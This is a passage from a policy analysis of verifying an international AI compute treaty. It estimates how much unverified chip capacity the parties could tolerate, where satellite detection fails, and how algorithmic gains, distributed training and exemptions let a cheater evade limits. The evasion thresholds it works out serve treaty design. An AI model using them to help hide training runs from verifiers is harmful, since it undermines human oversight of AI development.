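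The rule also protects the agreement from delays in research, because the chips stay unused until the tools for checking workloads are ready. This gives owners who want to use the chips a reason to help develop the tools. Scher and colleagues think once the verifier is tracking the chips, engineers could retrofit them with secure monitoring in one to two years.

But the owner still has the chips and could switch them back on after leaving the agreement. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

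### What destruction adds

Destroying the chips gives the other parties more time to respond if a state leaves the agreement. It lengthens what Scher and colleagues call the breakout time, the time between a group's first attempt to build a forbidden AI system and its success. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the factories that make them.

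Destroying only the chips would add much less breakout time, because factories could replace the 2025 stock in about 18 months. Scher and colleagues decided against general destruction because they think verifiers can track the chips and check their use, and the chips have many safe uses. They mention other ways to lengthen the breakout time, such as kill switches that let each side disable the other's clusters, or keeping the chips in third countries that could confiscate them.

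Destruction makes more sense for the oldest chips. Buying all the Nvidia and Google capacity sold in 2022 and 2023 would cost roughly $10 billion at the resale price of a four-year-old H100, and destroying it would leave the verifier with 1.6 million fewer H100-equivalents to monitor. The draft requires supervision of the destruction and a certificate for each case, because without a certificate the verifier can't tell a destroyed chip from a stolen one.

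### Idle chips and small owners

Switching chips off is expensive for their owners. At an accounting cost of $5,000 per H100 per year, 100,000 idle H100s would cost about $500 million a year. The owner would save only about $100 million in electricity, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 1.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its surrounding equipment. The US government can take private property for public use, but the Constitution requires it to pay compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest using this power to consolidate chips.

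Moving chips costs less than idling them, but the new sites need power and space. A million H100-equivalents would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Some chips would probably stay switched off for months because no site could take them.

The burden would fall most heavily on universities, startups and small cloud companies, since the largest owners could keep most of their chips where they are. Some small owners also have good reasons to keep their chips nearby. For example, a laboratory may connect them directly to its instruments.

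Scher and Thiergart propose tax incentives or help with infrastructure for small owners who place their chips in large data centers. Governments could also offer them cheap access to shared computers so that they don't need to buy chips. Scher and colleagues also suggest subsidizing electricity and letting owners sell their chips to the government. Free electricity for a million H100s would cost about $1 billion a year, compared with $25 billion to buy the chips new. Governments could start making these offers before any treaty exists. Small owners who accept would join the register voluntarily, which is easier than searching for them later.

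### Military sites, targets and secrecy

Military and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to refuse inspectors. Some of their data centers would exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents even without doing any AI work. The 2025 draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognize that other parties may see this as unfair. A cheater would also know to put forbidden work at these sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments not to build AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities, advice that is much easier to follow before construction than afterward.

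Consolidation also makes chips easier to attack. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because the threat of losing a site could deter its owner from breaking the agreement, but a government that expects war may disagree. Satellites can already find the largest data centers, so consolidation would mainly expose smaller clusters that are hard to locate today. A power failure or accident would also affect more users at once.

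Concentrating chips in monitored sites also gives the host government more power over its own citizens, since it could cut off a company or university by closing one site. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and applying verification only to large-scale computing. The 2025 draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is far below the thousands of chips they have in mind, so the draft would bring many more owners under this kind of control.

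## Deciding how much unverified compute to tolerate

Inspectors can guard or switch off only the chips they find. Some compute will remain unverified because owners hide it, the agreement exempts it, or inspectors have not reached it yet. How much the parties can tolerate depends on what someone could do with it.

### What the remainder could compute

The remainder comes from a subtraction:

remainder = total stock − capacity that at least one measure covers

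A chip that sits in a guarded building and also has a power sensor counts only once. To turn a number of chips into an amount of work, the verifier needs one more formula:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days.

One percent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, which could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took slightly less, about 5 × 10²⁶. A site with 10,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 10 megawatts, could in about 58 days perform the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. These figures assume that chips run at 40 percent of full speed. The timetable in the 2025 draft treaty assumed full speed, so the same number of chips takes 2.5 times as long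 here.

Leaving one percent of the stock unverified is a bigger problem now than it was at the end of 2025. If the stock was about 43 million in September 2026, one percent of it could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

Both calculations assume pooling, in which one party controls all the chips and can use them for one job, but this is often unrealistic. Epoch AI estimated that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's stock, roughly matching xAI's computing power at the time. A single owner could use those 660,000 H100-equivalents to perform 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, but many of the known deals involved only a few hundred chips. Pooling is still the safer assumption when the suspect is a government, which can order companies to hand over their chips. Aarne and Petrie also warn that governments may be able to make companies under their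 control falsify their records.

A verifier that counted only missing chips would overlook unexplained work on declared ones. Suppose owners declare 19 million chips, but the verifier can't explain 2 percent of their working time. That is equivalent to 380,000 chips working full time on something unknown, nearly twice the 200,000 in the first example. Unexplained time is harder to use for one large job than missing chips are, because inspectors watch the declared chips' cables and can switch the chips off.

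### How many chips a violation needs

The number of chips a cheater needs depends mostly on where the agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four cap training computation, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. According to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the American AI Diffusion Framework, since withdrawn, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

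| Training limit (operations) | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | H100s needed in a year | The 90-day number as a share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the 2025 draft treaty | 320 | 80 | 0.002% |
| 10²⁵ | Ban in one proposal; duties in the EU AI Act | 3,200 | 790 | 0.02% |
| 10²⁶ | American AI Diffusion Framework | 32,000 | 7,900 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two proposals | 320,000 | 79,000 | 1.6% |

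If the parties ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, they could leave about 1.6 percent of a stock of 20 million chips unverified, even if one party held all the unverified chips, as long as they could count on discovering a secret run within 90 days. If they ban runs above 10²⁴, they could leave only about one chip in 60,000 unverified. No census of existing chips is likely to be that accurate, so an agreement with such a low limit has to rely on the risk of getting caught to deter violations.

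A low limit also affects many more developers over time. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A verifier enforcing a ban at that level would have to monitor more than a few leading companies.

### Why finding hidden chips may fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which part of an agreement would fail first if the limit kept falling. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip into those sites, and finding existing chips outside them.

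They think the first two tasks hold up fairly well even if violations come to need fewer chips. Inspectors at a monitored site watch each chip, so it matters little whether a violation takes 100 chips or 100,000, although having more sites and owners to inspect would make the work more expensive. New chips come from a few factories that would be very hard to copy in secret. If a violation needed few enough chips, cheaters could eventually build small covert factories, but these would still be easier to find than the small data centers that could commit violations by then.

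Finding existing chips is different because the verifier has to look for traces, and small sites leave fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what an outsider could see at sites of three sizes if the owner did not try to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How common similar sites are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square meters | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW |
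| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning, found on 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of ordinary businesses |

Cooling is the most useful clue for finding data centers by satellite. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers next to a small building is suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that.

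A site of 10,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. An agreement can't rely on satellites to find a single smaller site that breaks it, even if the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How solid the 10-megawatt figure is

The satellite figure rests on one open study of a computer program that picks out data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very few, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may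 be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

Other evidence suggests that detection is harder than the figure implies. Epoch AI looks for data centers by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, but it decides where to look using news, rumors and existing databases. It told 404 Media, for the article *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of those sources, and that many smaller data centers, below 100 megawatts, could together hold significant computing power. These are gaps in Epoch AI's catalog, not limits of satellite images, but its search is closer to what a verifier would have to do than a test on sample images is.

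The conversion of 10 megawatts into 10,000 chips is approximate. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so 10 megawatts would supply about 8,300. Newer chips do more work with the same power. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, had about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment in September 2026, which Epoch AI projects will rise to about 2,300 in the third quarter of 2028. A 10-megawatt site would then hold 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400, growing by a factor of about 1.65 a year, close to the 1.6 that Scher and Thiergart use for chips in general.

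This trend matters only if new chips escape tracking. It doesn't make older chips harder to find, because an H100 made in 2023 will still draw as much power in 2028.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could supplement satellite images with documents from suppliers of other specialized data center equipment, news reports, social media posts, and inspections of suspect sites. Sales records would probably help most, because the verifier can use them to work out how many chips are missing. If it can account for all but 20,000 chips, it doesn't need to search for a hidden cluster of 100,000. Baker and colleagues still expect that hidden sites with strong security would be hard to find with these methods.

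Verification of legacy chips is weakest in the tasks that Koopmanschap and Barten consider manageable. They consider monitoring known chips feasible partly because their analysis excludes legacy and general-purpose chips without built-in security, which are most of the chips that an agreement about the installed base would cover. They also leave open whether attached devices can cover every case, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If the limit is high, such as 10²⁷ operations, the verifier may find all the large sites and still not know what the old chips in them are computing. If the limit is low, Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that hidden chips become the bigger problem.

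### Better algorithms lower the bar

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. The study's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to algorithms becoming 5.3 to 1.8 times as efficient each year.

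This uncertainty has large effects over several years. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. The table gives the number of H100s that could train an equally capable model in 90 days.

| Efficiency gain per year | Today | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 32,000 | 9,800 | 1,600 |
| 3 times | 32,000 | 3,600 | 130 |
| 5.3 times | 32,000 | 1,200 | 8 |

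The number falls below 10,000 chips, the point where satellite detection becomes doubtful, after about eight months at the fast rate, 13 months at the middle rate, and two years at the slow rate. An agreement meant to block a particular ability would therefore have to keep lowering its limit. Scher and Thiergart point out that using AI to automate AI research could speed up these gains.

Parties can try to slow the gains by restricting research. Koopmanschap and Barten list research bans as a subject for further study, and the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prohibits some AI research. But a research ban is harder to check than a chip count, because a new training method can exist in a researcher's head or a short file.

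### Training across many sites

If a cheater can train a model across several sites, the total size of the sites matters more than the size of each one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers, each too small for satellites to find reliably. They think a state would accept even a 30 percent higher cost for such a run. With that penalty, the chips could still perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, but with very fast connections between them.

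The 2025 draft treaty originally exempted clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concluded that many such clusters could, at least in principle, work together in secret. MIRI therefore added a memory limit, so that the treaty also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. It estimates that this nearly doubles a cheater's cost and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites. These estimates are uncertain because they come from a simulation that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

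Dividing a run among many sites also makes it easier to expose. Suppose that inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies together have a 5 percent chance of discovering any given site each month. Within three months, they would have about a 14 percent chance of finding a single site, but about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 20 sites if the chances are independent. The verifier would still have to link that site to the others. MIRI expects a secret network of small clusters to need tens of thousands of sites and many technicians to maintain them, any of whom might report it.

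Aarne and Petrie think it will probably never be feasible to use huge numbers of home computers to train models that are very powerful by the standards of the time. That is reasonable for frontier models, but it applies less to models that only match older ones, which take less compute to train every year.

### Rules about running models

An agreement may also need to cover what people do with models that already exist. Scher and Thiergart explain that training a large model from scratch usually takes the most computation, so it is the easiest to monitor. Adapting a finished model takes much less. The 2025 draft bans adaptation above 10²³ operations, which 32 H100s could perform in 90 days.

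Running a model takes even less compute. Anyone can run a small model on a laptop, and a single eight-GPU server can hold a much larger one. If running a particular model even once is dangerous, any realistic amount of unverified compute is too much. Verification then has to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from leaving a few guarded sites. Scher and Thiergart think this could take years to do well against the most capable governments, and counting chips can't recover weights that have already leaked.

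If the danger comes only from running a model at large scale, the number of chips matters. Suppose one GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, as Cankaya and colleagues assumed for their gateway, and an AI agent needs 50. A hidden site with 1,000 GPUs could then run 40,000 agents. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agents can do.

### Whether governing the frontier is enough

An agreement may still be useful as compute requirements fall. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which better algorithms help everyone, so developers with more chips can build even stronger models. If an agreement covers the most capable models at any given time, monitoring the organizations with the most computing power may be enough.

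Aarne and Petrie expect developers with large amounts of computing power to stay ahead and to use their stronger systems to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding and fixing security flaws. A given ability would become less dangerous over time. On this view, a verifier can govern the "ever-moving frontier" instead of keeping everyone below a fixed level forever. The parties would renegotiate the thresholds as technology changed. They could lower the size limit for clusters of chips without verification features if oversight was working badly, or raise it if oversight was working well.

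The argument depends on whether defenders can use their lead quickly enough. More computing power could help a government detect cyberattacks and fix software, but it may help little against a single release of a dangerous germ. The argument also assumes that lawful developers can keep building stronger models. If the agreement caps their models at 10²⁶ operations, a party with 300,000 hidden H100s could perform nine times as many in 90 days. Under a strict cap, a hidden project may therefore be the only one still advancing, so an agreement to halt AI development can tolerate much less unverified compute than one that only slows it.

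Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that lawful development continues under joint American and Chinese control. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group assumes that a rival hides the other 1.5 percent and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that the rival would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan is to solve the main safety problems before then. The plan also sets a deadline because no such agreement could work once ordinary university computers could train dangerous models.

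Both figures deserve caution. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips alone made up about 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, so a census would have to find more than half of them to reach 98.5 percent. The group itself is unsure about the decade. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it calls its model of secret projects a best guess, says many team members had different intuitions, and expects that further work could improve the model a lot.

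### What each exemption lets through

Every agreement will leave out some hardware because checking it would cost too much or intrude on too many people. This will most likely include gaming cards, small clusters and old chips.

Consumer GPUs, mostly sold for games, are the hardest chips to bring under verification. Aarne and Petrie consider a recall impractical because millions of people own them. They would exempt these cards, even though the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data center chips. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice quickly if a state or a major company used them on a large scale. Distributors could also show that a random sample of the cards they sold went to ordinary customers. If a card does a third of the work of an H100, reaching 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would take about 10,000 cards, before counting losses from slow connections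 between them. Such a purchase would be conspicuous, although a government might hide it more easily than a company. The exemption would still let people run and adapt smaller models.

At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so one exempt cluster of that size is no threat to the draft treaty's training ban. But it could reach the draft's limit of 10²³ operations for adapting models in about six months. The exemption also matters if someone can pool the clusters. If 1 percent of a stock of 50 million chips were in exempt clusters of 16, there would be about 31,000 such clusters.

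Exempting old chip generations would leave inspectors fewer chips to check, but even a small share of total capacity can be a lot of compute. Ampere chips such as the A100 made up only about 3 percent of Nvidia's capacity in September 2025, but that was roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if one party could pool them. There were on the order of a million of these chips, many with as much memory as an H100, so they would be well suited to running models. Exempting everything Nvidia and Google sold in 2022 and 2023 would leave 1.6 million H100-equivalents unverified, several times more than the hidden chips in most of the examples above.

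The parties can reduce the risk by requiring registration even for holdings too small to inspect. Aarne and Petrie recommend a low threshold for registering data center chips, because a registry costs little and makes it much easier to add oversight later if the chips prove more dangerous than expected. An owner of 12 A100s would then register them but not be inspected. If the same chips later turned up in a large cluster, the verifier would know where they came from.

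### One stock over five years

The measures can now be combined in a single example. Suppose an agreement starts with a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, about what the trend in sales suggests for the end of 2026. None of these chips has the features that the agreement requires. The schedule rests on these assumptions:

- Owners fail to declare 2 percent of the stock, between Plan A's 1.5 percent and the 3 percent that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved. The verifier never finds these chips. Another 1 percent is in exempt small clusters.
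- At entry, inspectors can guard sites with 60 percent of the stock. The remaining declared chips stay switched off until their owners move them, which takes less than two years.
- Crews retrofit 10 million H100-equivalents in the second year and up to 50 million in each later year. The higher figure is roughly what 1,000 crews could do if the average chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.
- If production continues, the stock grows 2.5 times a year for two years, then 1.5 times a year because electricity becomes scarce. Chips with built-in verification go on sale after two years. One new chip in 1,000 escapes tracking.
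- If production stops, 98 percent of the chips still work after two years and 50 percent after five. The first case ignores failures, which would make little difference there.

All amounts in the table are in millions of H100-equivalents, except for the last two rows.

| | At entry | 2 years, production continues | 5 years, production continues | 2 years, production frozen | 5 years, production frozen |
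|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock | 50 | 312 | 1,055 | 49 | 25 |
| Built-in verification | 0 | 0 | 741 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrofitted | 0 | 10 | 160 | 10 | 24 |
| In guarded sites, no devices | 30 | 301 | 151 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Switched off | 18.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undeclared since entry | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Exempt small clusters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| New chips that escaped tracking | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
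| Remainder (sum of the last three rows) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Remainder as a share of the stock | 3% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3% | 3% |
| Operations in 90 days if one party pooled the remainder | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

If chip production continues, the unverified remainder would shrink from 3 percent of the world's stock to 0.2 percent over five years, even as it grew by a million H100-equivalents. A lawful developer with 5 percent of the world's capacity would have 2.5 million H100-equivalents when the agreement enters into force and 53 million five years later. The whole remainder would fall from 60 percent of that developer's capacity to about 5 percent, which is reassuring only if it is enough for the agreement to govern frontier AI development.

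By the fifth year, the new chips that escaped tracking equal the chips that owners hid at the start. If one new chip in 100 escaped instead of one in 1,000, the escaped chips would total about 10 million. After the first couple of years, watching factories and deliveries would therefore limit the remainder more than searching for old chips would. Slower growth would affect the remainder less. At the 2.25 times a year that AI 2027 projected, the stock would reach 253 million after two years instead of 312 million, and the remainder would be 0.7 percent of it.

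The biggest uncertainty after two years is in the row for guarded sites without devices. If inspectors could explain all but 1 percent of the work on those 301 million H100-equivalents, the gap would still be 3 million, more than the whole remainder. The parties could require owners to keep these chips switched off, but in a growing industry that would leave most of the world's newest chips unused, and companies would press hard for weaker rules.

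Freezing chip production makes the verifier's job easier. Crews finish all the declared chips in the third year, no new chips can leak, and half the hidden chips break down by the fifth year. But the hidden share stays at 3 percent, because hidden chips fail no faster than declared ones and lawful users get no new chips. Hidden chips might even last longer if their owner rarely uses them. Better algorithms would also make the surviving chips more useful. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the 750,000 H100-equivalents left after five years could do as much as more than 180 million could have done when the agreement took effect. A production freeze therefore works much better if the parties also slow research on algorithms.

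A party that held the entire remainder at entry could break every limit discussed above. A limit of 10²⁷ operations would hold for 90 days if no party could pool more than about a fifth of the remainder, and for a year if none could pool more than a twentieth. A limit of 10²⁶ would hold for 90 days only if no party could pool more than about 2 percent. The parties therefore need to know how the missing chips are divided between countries, not just the world total.

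The parties can also cheaply reduce the amount of unverified compute by registering the exempt clusters, which account for a third of it when the agreement takes effect. A registered cluster of 16 chips would still not be inspected, but if its owner sold the chips, the verifier would know whom to ask about them.
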